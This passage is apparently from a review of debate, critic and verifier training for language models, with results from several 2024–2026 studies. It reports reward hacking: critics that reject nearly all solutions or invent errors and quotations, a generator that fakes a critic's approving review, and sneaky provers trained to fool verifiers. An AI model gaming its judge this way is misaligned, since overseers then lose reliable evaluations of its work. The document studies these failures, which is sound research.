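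After about 50 updates in the four-turn game, however, the Llama judge's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn game, it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked right, then attack it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer answer. The same trend appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

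Solutions could improve while the judge got worse, perhaps because each solution was compared with others to the same problem. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the answer key 80% of the time. Later it accepts only 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, and its agreement falls to 35%. But a correct solution is now four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, and because the average reward is very low, the few accepted solutions get a large advantage. A harsh judge therefore does limited damage as long as it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

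*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that learning through debate can be brittle, because an unreliable judge can reduce accuracy disproportionately. The experiment by Wells and colleagues is also preliminary. They report one random seed, and they spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. They also didn't run a version with a fixed critic, so the results can't show whether it mattered that the critic was a live copy.

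### Prefix-then-diverge sampling

The most complete of the three studies is the critique game that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind. The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, plays both generator and critic, and the judge is a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resemble the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge alone solves about 67% of the validation problems. The policy starts slightly below that rate and soon exceeds it.

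To find out which solutions or critiques work best, the training program needs several versions of the same turn to compare. Branching rollouts get them by splitting the game at every turn. Kenton and colleagues split it at only one, with a procedure they call *prefix-then-diverge*:

1. The program takes a problem and picks one turn of the game at random, with equal probability for each turn.
2. The current policy plays every earlier turn once. These texts are the prefix.
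3. At the chosen turn, the policy writes several independent versions.
4. From each version, the policy plays the remaining turns once.
5. The judge votes eight times on each finished game.
6. The update trains the policy only on the versions of the chosen turn. All the other texts serve as context.

Suppose the program picks the critic's turn, and the policy writes one solution and four critiques of it. If the solution gets 6, 4, 4 and 2 of the eight votes in each game, the critiques earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and the update favours the last one. Because all four critiques attack the same solution, the differences in score come only from the critiques and noise in the votes.

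If the program picks the generator's turn, the policy writes four solutions and one critique of each. The comparison is now noisier, because a good solution can score badly if it gets an unusually sharp critique. Several critiques per solution would reduce this noise but take more compute.

A three-turn version of the game adds a rebuttal by the generator. This reduces the share of each batch that trains the solution from half to a third, although Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only the solution at deployment. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. The critic may even lie, as long as the generator's first answer becomes more accurate.

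### Accuracy with and without a critic

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the answer key. To get this figure, Kenton and colleagues found the step at which each run did best on the validation problems and combined the results around those steps within each group. The three runs without a critic differ only in their random seed. The four with a critic used word limits of 50, 100 and 150 and one alternative prompt. Kenton and colleagues justify pooling these four by noting that their results varied about as much as those of the three seeds.

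They estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic raises peak accuracy, but they say this is overconfident because the analysis treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Picking the best training step and measuring accuracy on the same data also inflates the peaks. This may inflate the debate figure more, because a run that levels off near its maximum has more good steps to pick from than one that peaks and drops. The higher peak is the less certain of the study's two main results, given seven runs and a difference of 2 points.

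After accuracy peaked, it stayed close to its maximum with a critic, but without one it fell while the reward kept rising. This matters more than two extra points of peak accuracy, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

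$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is 0.40. If it later accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only five points, to 75%, but its MCC falls to 0.08 because the policy can now get almost any wrong solution accepted.

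In the runs without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator had learned to write as if the review were already over, adding comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions is to a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the eighth has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator counted the ways each of the first seven letters could either still be on the pile or not, and answered $2^7 = 128$. That count is right only if the ninth letter arrives right after lunch. The ninth letter may already have been typed, or may arrive at any point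 in the afternoon, so if $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704. The real judge accepted the solution, which included an invented critic's review of the argument that concluded, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws."

Against a real critic, the generator did not go as far as such tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one late game, it claimed a minimum value that would require a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that the equation has only one real root at that value, and the judge ruled against the solution.

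Besides the critic, the two groups differed in how fast the generator changed. Training two roles at once was less stable, so Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. The resulting slower change in the generator may partly explain why the judge stayed reliable for longer. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much slower training contributed. Slower training can't easily explain the higher peak, though.

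Reward hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. With only 20% of the training problems, all the runs moved faster, but the gap between training and validation reward widened far more when the reward came from the answer key than when it came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes the same mistakes on all kinds of problems, so a trick learned on a few can work on many others, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some.

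### The cross-play heatmap

Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from different points in one debate run to test whether the players were still improving or only cycling. Each player faced opponents from the same point in training, from 5% of the run earlier, and from 5% later. They plotted the generator's win rate as a coloured grid, with a column for each generator checkpoint and a row for each critic checkpoint.

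The critic stays the same along each row, and only the generator changes. If the generator from the 20% mark wins 55% of its games against a certain critic and the one from the 25% mark wins 60%, the generator has become better at beating that critic. The generator stays the same down each column, so a falling win rate means that the critic is improving. The generator's progress was visible until about 40% of the way through training, where validation accuracy also levelled off. The critic's progress was visible only for about the first 25%. After those points, neither player consistently did better than its earlier versions.

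Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling. The late part of the grid is evidence against the simplest kind, in which each version beats the one just before it, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, because later versions had no such advantage. But a cycle could also produce the early part of the grid, since each new version in a cycle does better against recent opponents. Ruling out a slow cycle would require games between checkpoints from opposite ends of the run, for example to test whether the final critic can still catch the first generator's mistakes.

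The answer key partly fills this gap for the generator. The generator's solutions became more accurate as it won more games, which wouldn't happen if it were only cycling through strategies. There is no comparable check on the critic, which could switch from one style of attack to another without getting better at finding errors.

### Word limits and the balance between players

Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to the order of play. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write the solution before seeing the attack. In the runs without a word limit, the accuracy of the solutions collapsed when the critic came to win almost every game. One reason may be that when every solution scores close to zero, the differences between scores are mostly noise in the judge's votes, so the updates contain little useful signal.

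To enforce the word limit, Kenton and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew with every word over it. The limit also applies to rebuttals, but not to the generator's solution or either player's private reasoning, so the critic can think at length but must argue briefly. All three limits gave similar accuracy. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type, and occasionally dominated the game. The limit helps stop the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error, which may take more than 150 words.

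Critics ended up behaving the same way whether or not the prompt asked them to be honest, because they were rewarded only for rejections. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and mention only errors that change the answer, while another told it to find the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training, critics with either prompt often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did. Some of their later objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

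Even a critic that knows the correct answer may fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the critic, which had the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. If so, a stronger critic would do little to improve the verdicts as long as the judge stays the same.

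Sharing one set of weights also has a drawback, because what the policy learns as a critic can interfere with what it learns as a generator. Separate weights would avoid this but take twice the memory. The study did not include a run with separate weights, so it is unknown how much the two roles interfered with each other.

### Frozen critics and paired solutions

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that didn't train, using existing models called through an API. In preliminary experiments, debate with these frozen critics did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. The researchers conclude that training the critic together with the generator is essential.

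The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The paper mentions the experiment in a single sentence, together with a variant of the game that allowed draws, and gives no accuracy figures. Unlike the live copy, the frozen critics weren't checkpoints of the policy and had never practised persuading this particular judge. A frozen critic might fail because it can't keep up with the generator's newest strategies, or because it never learned what convinces the judge. In the first case the critic would need regular updates, but in the second a single well-trained checkpoint might do just as well without any.

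A fair test would use the policy's own checkpoints as critics. One run could keep the critic from the 40% mark, another could replace it every few hundred updates, and a third could use a live copy, with everything else equal. The API experiment compares none of these, so it gives no information about refresh intervals. *RLAC* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar result for factual writing and code, where training the critic along with the generator worked better than using a fixed critic. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, by contrast, a more damaging critic barely improved the solutions.

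In the pairwise runs mentioned earlier, each solution competed with one from a live copy, much as in SPO, but neither copy could comment on the other's work. The policy exploited the judge faster than it did without a rival. Kenton and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of verdicts, so extra judging doesn't explain the difference. Any protection the critic provides seems to come from pointing at specific parts of a solution rather than from competition itself.

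### Why the 2026 runs disagree

Both 2026 groups found that a critic improves the solutions, but Wells and colleagues' judge became much less reliable during training, while DeepMind's remained about as reliable as before. Carro and colleagues, who reviewed both groups' work, consider debate a promising way to train models but exploitation of the judge an unsolved problem.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the difficulty of the task. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise most wrong solutions, which they think is why Wells and colleagues restricted it to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind run, more than a third of the policy's first solutions were wrong. If almost every solution is correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real errors to find and has to make errors up to win more games.

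The judges were also very different. DeepMind's judge reasoned step by step and could solve two thirds of the problems itself. When Kenton and colleagues weakened it by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to behave much like the one in Wells and colleagues' run. It invented quotations, accused the generator of misreading the problem, and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Kenton and colleagues now think that players in debate training will hack the judge by default unless something restrains them. The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline results, because DeepMind's main runs had both a short word limit and a fairly capable judge.

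Who spoke last also made a difference. In both of Wells and colleagues' games, the critic spoke last and used that turn for the late reversal. In DeepMind's three-turn game, the generator speaks last, with a rebuttal. With the weakened judge, verdicts stayed more reliable in this game than in the two-turn game, and the solutions became almost as accurate as with the full-strength judge and no rebuttal. With the full-strength judge, the rebuttal brought no benefit. That may be why Arnesen and colleagues also saw no gain from a second turn, though their judge lacked information rather than ability.

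*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a companion post to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggests a limit to these results. It found that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of ability. However, its models weren't being trained, and it measured the judge's verdicts rather than the solutions. In training, solutions can improve without better verdicts. Wells and colleagues' judge became worse at recognising correct solutions while the policy became better at writing them. Something similar happened at DeepMind when Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The generator soon ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, while the critic kept inventing errors. The verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate, but the solutions reached about the same peak accuracy.

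It is unclear why accuracy survived a dominant critic in one study and collapsed in the other. Wells and colleagues' judge may have stayed slightly harsher on wrong solutions than on right ones, even though it rejected most of the right ones. In the DeepMind study, a critic with unlimited space may have eliminated that difference. Training length may also matter, since Wells and colleagues based their cost estimate on runs of 100 updates, and accuracy might have collapsed in a longer run.

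## Critics and verifiers retrained in rounds

When a model trains against a live copy of itself, both players change with every update. In *alternating training*, a generator and a critic take turns being trained. Developers freeze the critic while they train the generator against it, then retrain the critic on the generator's new solutions, including the mistakes the critic missed, and start another round. Often the critic's score is the reward, with no separate judge, and researchers then usually call the critic a *verifier*.

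Refreshing a snapshot opponent only requires copying the policy's current weights, but a verifier has to be retrained to detect errors it has just missed. That retraining needs something other than the verifier to determine which solutions were wrong.

The main drawback of freezing the critic is that it catches a smaller share of errors as the generator changes. Suppose a critic catches 90% of arithmetic slips but only 20% of proofs that skip a case. If 95% of the generator's errors are slips and the rest are skipped cases, the critic catches 86.5% of all errors. Training then removes most of the slips, because they rarely earn reward. Once slips make up only 20% of the remaining errors, the same critic catches 34% of them.

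Training in rounds gives the generator a fixed reward and the critic a fixed dataset. Kenton and colleagues found training less stable when both roles changed at once. Developers can also test a new critic before using it. *Reward Engine* (2026), a method for agents that use software tools, tests its reward on counterexamples, checks each repair against all the cases collected so far, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. But each round adds the work of sampling solutions, labelling them and retraining the critic, whereas a single run against a live copy keeps both players up to date.

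### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used alternating training at OpenAI to make solutions easier to check. Training a model only to answer grade-school maths problems correctly made its solutions more accurate but much harder for people to follow, so they also rewarded the model, called the *prover*, for convincing a small verifier. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier was pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

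The prover has two roles, set by the prompt. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover starts from its original weights and trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier.
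3. Solutions from the new prover, half of them correct and half wrong, join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Only the mixture of training data carries over from one round to the next. It always includes solutions from the initial prover and from every earlier round, with equal shares for the earlier rounds, so the verifier keeps training on earlier provers' tricks. This resembles fictitious play only on the verifier's side, because the verifier responds to a mixture of all past provers while each prover responds only to the latest verifier.

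Resetting the weights each round means the prover has to relearn everything, but it also makes the rounds easier to compare. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training also stay constant, so if a later verifier is harder to fool, the most likely reason is the kind of errors it was trained on.

Kirchner and colleagues model a game in which the verifier moves first, choosing its strategy to account for the prover's best response. They prove that at any equilibrium, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them and rejects every wrong solution. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function, and it doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

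The reward used in practice differs from the one in the theory. It compares each solution's score with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. If a solution scores above average, its reward is its margin over the average when it fits the role, and minus that margin when it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose four helpful solutions score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and only the first and third are correct. Their rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1, so the third solution, though correct, gets a lower reward than the second, which is wrong but more convincing.

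A reward that put correctness first worked less well, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need longer to succeed in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had settled into different styles, which would let the verifier learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. A small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout this training. With the reward that put convincingness first, the classifier did little better than chance by the last round.

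### What changed from round to round

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people found the solutions easier to check by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the initial model's and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only on right answers.

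The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive it, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these provers learned within 8,000 steps to exploit a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had a thousandth, provers trained on two of the three rewards kept fooling it until the fifth round.

A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and led to nearly meaningless text. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Poor settings may explain both failures, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, a copy of the policy would make a poor verifier, at least when nothing else checks its verdicts.

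In another experiment, they dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for its verifier score, as in ordinary RLHF. Each round ran until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. They then added solutions from the whole round to the verifier's training data, and in later rounds accuracy generally took longer to fall that far. Retraining on a policy's own exploits can therefore delay reward hacking even when no player is assigned to deceive. It didn't measurably help people judge the solutions, although that result comes from a small pilot study with design flaws.

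All of these experiments used problems with known answers. Without them, the same loop could pass the verifier's mistakes on to its successor.

### An older critic as the better opponent

*SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check mathematical solutions one step at a time. The generator and the critic start as separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each learns its role from examples. The generator rewrites a correct step from another model's solution so that it contains an error. A solver model then tries to finish the problem several times from each version. The altered step counts as wrong only if at least 75% of attempts succeed from the original and none succeed from the altered version. If the critic then spots the error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1. If it misses the error, it gets −1 and the generator gets +1.

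One round of games raised the critic's average score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-annotated solution steps, from 70.8% to 76.8%. For the second round, Chen and colleagues tried two opponents for the new generator. The generator won only 13.2% of games against the new critic, and training on those games lowered the critic's score to 72.0%. It won 32.5% against the original critic, and training on those games raised the score to 77.7%.

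Chen and colleagues conclude that a critic learns more from a balanced game. One reason may be that a lopsided game yields fewer useful comparisons. The critic writes four critiques of each altered step, and each training pair needs a right one and a wrong one. If the four critiques were independent, about 78% of steps would have both at a generator win rate of 32.5%, but only 43% would at a win rate of 13.2%.

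The result may have another explanation. The second-round critic started from the original critic's weights, so the original critic's critiques were on-policy data for it, while the newer critic's would not have been. A fair test of balance would keep the critic the same and vary only the difficulty of the errors. Even so, the result shows that playing the two newest models against each other isn't always the best way to produce training data.

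An average score can also obscure a change in how readily the critic marks steps as wrong. On PRM800K, another set of annotated steps, the first round raised the share of wrong steps the critic caught from 74.2% to 86.1%, but lowered the share of correct steps it accepted from 67.8% to 59.4%. The second round brought the two figures to 76.9% and 74.8%. On DeltaBench, which contains longer chains of reasoning, the first round instead made the critic more lenient.

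### A verifier that labels its own training data

Because a proof has no final answer to compare with a key, Shao, Luo and colleagues had mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors) or 1 (complete) in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the mathematician's score.

This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues closed it with a *meta-verifier*, a model trained on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. Its rating became a factor in the verifier's reward, and the average quality score it gave the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the same model supplied both the reward and the score, some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

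The generator starts from the verifier's weights, the reverse of training a critic from the policy's weights. It writes a proof and then assesses it, with the proof counting for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. If the proof is worthless, an accurate assessment still earns 0.24, while calling it perfect earns nothing. Before the next round, Shao and colleagues fine-tune a checkpoint that can both write and assess proofs, and the new verifier starts from that checkpoint.

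As the generator improves, experts need longer to find its errors, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the flaws it reports. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

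Repeated analysis works well for flaws that the verifier detects only sometimes. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of detecting a flaw, 16 attempts have a 97% chance of finding it. But if the verifier can never detect the flaw, the automated procedure would label the proof perfect regardless of the number of attempts, and the next verifier would learn to accept it. Shao and colleagues say that their quality checks found good agreement with expert judgment, which is reassuring about errors that experts can find.

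With a large amount of search, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. These results don't show how much of the model's ability came from retraining the verifier, because the experiments include no version with a verifier trained only once.

### Updating the critic continuously

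Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 acts as its own critic on tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, by comparing pairs of its responses against a set of written criteria. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learns to do this during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then continuously updates the critic using the model's responses to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so the policy and critic improve together rather than in separate rounds.

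This keeps the critic familiar with the policy's latest outputs. It also relies on skills transferring between tasks, and that transfer may be weak, because practice at spotting a wrong integral doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging a short story. The report credits the method with broad improvements, but its description includes no comparison with a frozen critic. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent and ties the critic's feedback more directly to the task's official score. The critic receives that score before it writes any feedback, and its prompt tells it to rely strictly on the score.

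| System | Where the critic starts | When it changes | Outside signal | Evidence for updating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Original small verifier, every round | After each round of prover training | Known answers | Later verifiers are harder to fool |
| SPC | Separate copy of the generator's base model | After each set of games | Solver's success rate from each step | Two rounds helped, but pairing the two newest models hurt |
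| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Checkpoint combining both skills, from the second round on | After each round of generator training | Expert scores, later automated labels | No separate test |
| Kimi K2 | The policy itself | Continuously | Tasks with checkable answers | No comparison given with the method |

### Self-made bugs and real ones

Both the sneaky prover and SPC's generator make mistakes on purpose. A critic trained on such mistakes could learn to find them but remain poor at finding those that people and models make by accident. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, tested for this kind of problem with a model that creates and repairs bugs. The two roles share one set of weights and train together, so this is live self-play rather than alternating training.

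The bug-making role receives a correct program and edits it until it fails at least one test. The repairing role then makes four attempts to fix it. The bug-making role receives a reward of 1 if the share of successful repairs falls within a middle range, and a penalty if all or none succeed. This keeps the bugs difficult but solvable, and the tests check every repair objectively. The reward doesn't require the bugs to resemble those a programmer would write.

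To measure drift, Choi and colleagues paired each of 127 programming tasks with four faulty programs: one into which people had introduced errors, one failed language model solution that people had edited, and two unedited failures, from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. During self-play, the model's repair rates on these programs rose and then declined, most clearly for the two kinds that people had altered, while it kept getting better at repairing its own bugs.

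Their remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources but from other tasks. Some of them replace self-made bugs in the repair training. The bug-maker also earns extra reward when its edit is more similar to the reference edits than its recent edits were on average. A code-embedding model measures this similarity by turning each edit into a list of numbers that can be compared.

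| Training | Human bugs | Human-edited model bugs | Qwen bugs | gpt-oss bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored to human bugs | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| Anchored to model bugs | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% | 34.4% |
| Anchored to all four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

(The paper prints the averages of the two middle rows the other way round. The ones here match the columns.)

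The evidence for drift is real but limited. Plain self-play still beat the untrained model on average, 29.1% to 25.8%, because Choi and colleagues used a separate set of validation tasks to choose the checkpoint. Stopping at the right time therefore avoided much of the harm. Anchoring helped most with bugs from language models. On purely human bugs, the full method beat self-play by 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks.

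Only adding real bugs to the repair training raised the average slightly, from 29.1% to 29.5%. Only rewarding the bug-maker for bugs that resemble real ones raised it to 30.9%, and doing both raised it to 36.1%. Choi and colleagues think the two measures fix different problems, since the reward changes what the bug-maker produces and the added bugs keep the repairer practicing on real ones.

Their results also allow a comparison between a frozen and a learning opponent. One baseline trained only the repairing role, on reference bugs mixed with bugs from a frozen copy of the starting model, and averaged 27.9%. Self-play with the same reference bugs but no reward for resemblance averaged 29.5%. Letting the bug-maker learn added only about 1.6 points, which is small for 508 test programs. The gain was large only when the resemblance reward also pushed the bug-maker toward realistic bugs.

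### When the judge uses the critic

In a critique game, a better critic can improve the reward only through the judge. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic must classify answers better than the judge does, and the judge must check the critic's statements rather than summarise them as testimony. Neither condition held in the two model pairings where the critic made no difference. In those pairings, the rate at which judges checked answers fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. Since both conditions failed together, the study can't show whether either would be enough alone.

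In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider reducing wrong acceptances more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds reward. But when the update compares each solution with the average for its problem, as in the run by Wells and colleagues, rejecting a correct solution can also make the model less likely to produce it.

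The critic in this study was free to agree with the answer, but the critics in the DeepMind runs rarely agreed by the end of training. A critic that helps the judge before training may therefore stop helping once it is trained.

Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before deployment, and a developer could repeat the check after every round on a small set of problems with known answers. If the critic no longer classifies answers better than the judge, it needs retraining. If the critic is still better but the verdicts aren't improving, the judge probably needs to change. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody has yet published a training run that uses this check to decide when to retrain a critic.

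## Comparisons of opponent schedules

An *opponent schedule* is the rule that determines which opponent the policy faces at each point in training. To measure its effect, researchers have to train the same model on the same task several times, changing only the schedule. Few studies do this. DeepMind's frozen critics weren't checkpoints of the policy, for example, and the two opponents in SPC differed both in strength and in how closely their critiques matched the model being trained. The closest thing to a controlled comparison used a card game, with a small neural network as the player instead of a language model.

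### Three opponents in a card game

In Big 2, four players start with 13 cards each and race to get rid of them. Players see their own hand and the cards already played, but not the other hands. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained each agent on 320,000 games, in 5,000 batches of 64, which took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop.

The study compares three kinds of opponent. In the live-copy runs, the current policy played all four seats. In the pool runs, the learner's opponents were the current policy or any of up to 20 earlier checkpoints. In the fixed-opponent runs, a hand-written strategy called Smart played the other three seats. Smart is designed to shed many cards without breaking up useful combinations.

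Patwa ran each schedule with two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of moves directly, while Monte Carlo Q learns to predict the final score after each possible move and picks the move with the best prediction. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games against each of three sets of opponents: three random players, three copies of Greedy (a rule that plays the weakest legal cards), and three copies of Smart. In these four-player games, an agent as good as its opponents would win 25% of the time.

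| Algorithm | Training opponent | Wins against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Live copy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Checkpoint pool | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Live copy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Checkpoint pool | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

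The live copy was the best training opponent in every column. Training against it even prepared the policy better for playing Smart than training against Smart did, although with unlimited training, a policy that only met Smart should learn a best response to it. Patwa suggests that a deterministic opponent leads to the same kinds of position repeatedly, so the policy sees too little of the game. With old checkpoints, the policy instead spends part of its limited training on opponents it can already beat. Patwa adds that the variety of a pool might help over a longer run.

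The ranking of the other two opponents depends on the algorithm. With PPO, training against the pool beat Smart-only training in all three tests, but with Monte Carlo Q it lost in all three.

The live copy's lead over the pool is small with PPO. It is 1.4 points against random players, which is about one standard error. Averaged over the three tests, it is 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.1, so luck in the test games probably doesn't explain all of it. But each row of the table comes from a single training run, so how much the results would vary with a different random seed is unknown.

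The live copy also produced more training data. An agent learns from the moves at every seat it controls: four seats in the live-copy runs, only the learner's seats in the pool runs, and one seat in the Smart runs. If the learner held one seat per game in the pool runs, the live copy generated about four times as many moves to learn from. PPO updates the weights on each group of 256 moves, so more data also meant more updates. Monte Carlo Q made exactly one update per batch whatever the opponent, yet the live copy's average lead over the pool was 5.0 points, twice its lead under PPO. Extra updates therefore can't fully explain the live copy's lead, although each Monte Carlo Q update still averaged over more moves in the live-copy runs.

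Tuning may also have favoured the live copy. PPO's objective included a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices. Patwa tested three sizes of bonus in training against a live copy, then used the best one for all three opponents. The bonus affected win rates more than the choice between live copy and pool did. Without it, the policy trained against a live copy won only 85.4%, 58.2% and 37.1% of its games, less than the policy trained against the pool won with it.

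All the test opponents followed simple rules. The trained agents never played each other, and the study did not train an exploiter against them. Developers use pools mainly to prevent forgetting and cycling, but a policy with both problems could still beat Greedy most of the time. The results therefore support using a live copy to learn quickly on a small budget, but they provide little evidence about whether it leaves the policy with weaknesses that a pool would have removed.

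### Matching language models by strength

Researchers often test whether self-play works for language models at all, rather than comparing opponents. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved at instruction following, mathematics and coding by playing against itself, with no additional training data. This result is useful where data are scarce, but playing against an older copy might have worked just as well. Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* that another method, SPIRAL, extends self-play to zero-sum games and automatically generates a curriculum of opponents.

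Their own study does vary the opponent, but it uses different language models rather than checkpoints of one policy. Two models from a group answer the same instruction, and the rest of the group scores both answers from 1 to 10. Each model has a reputation, a rating similar to Elo, that rises when it wins. Scores from models with higher reputations count for more. The models then train on the results with either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to one prompt. The study sets this up as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move before the others respond. The leader is an algorithm that picks the instructions, favouring those on which the models' answers still differ in quality.

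To choose an opponent, the program divides each candidate's difference in reputation by the largest difference available, which gives a gap $g$ between 0 and 1. It then draws a candidate with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(g-g^*)^2}{2\times 0.15^2}\right),$$

where $g^*$ is the target gap. If the target is 0.5, candidates with gaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 have chances of about 14%, 85% and 0.4%. (A fifth of duels ignore the rule and use a random opponent.) By default, the target falls from 1 to 0 during training. The idea is that lopsided duels provide clear preference pairs early on, and duels between near-equals provide finer distinctions later. This is the reverse of the argument that Irving and colleagues made for self-play, in which evenly matched opponents help from the start.

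Hahn and colleagues tested four rules on MATH with a group of eight models.

| Rule for choosing the opponent | Iterations | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model baseline | | 85.7% |
| Gap shrinks during training (default) | 8 | 86.5% |
| Gap grows during training | 2 | 87.8% |
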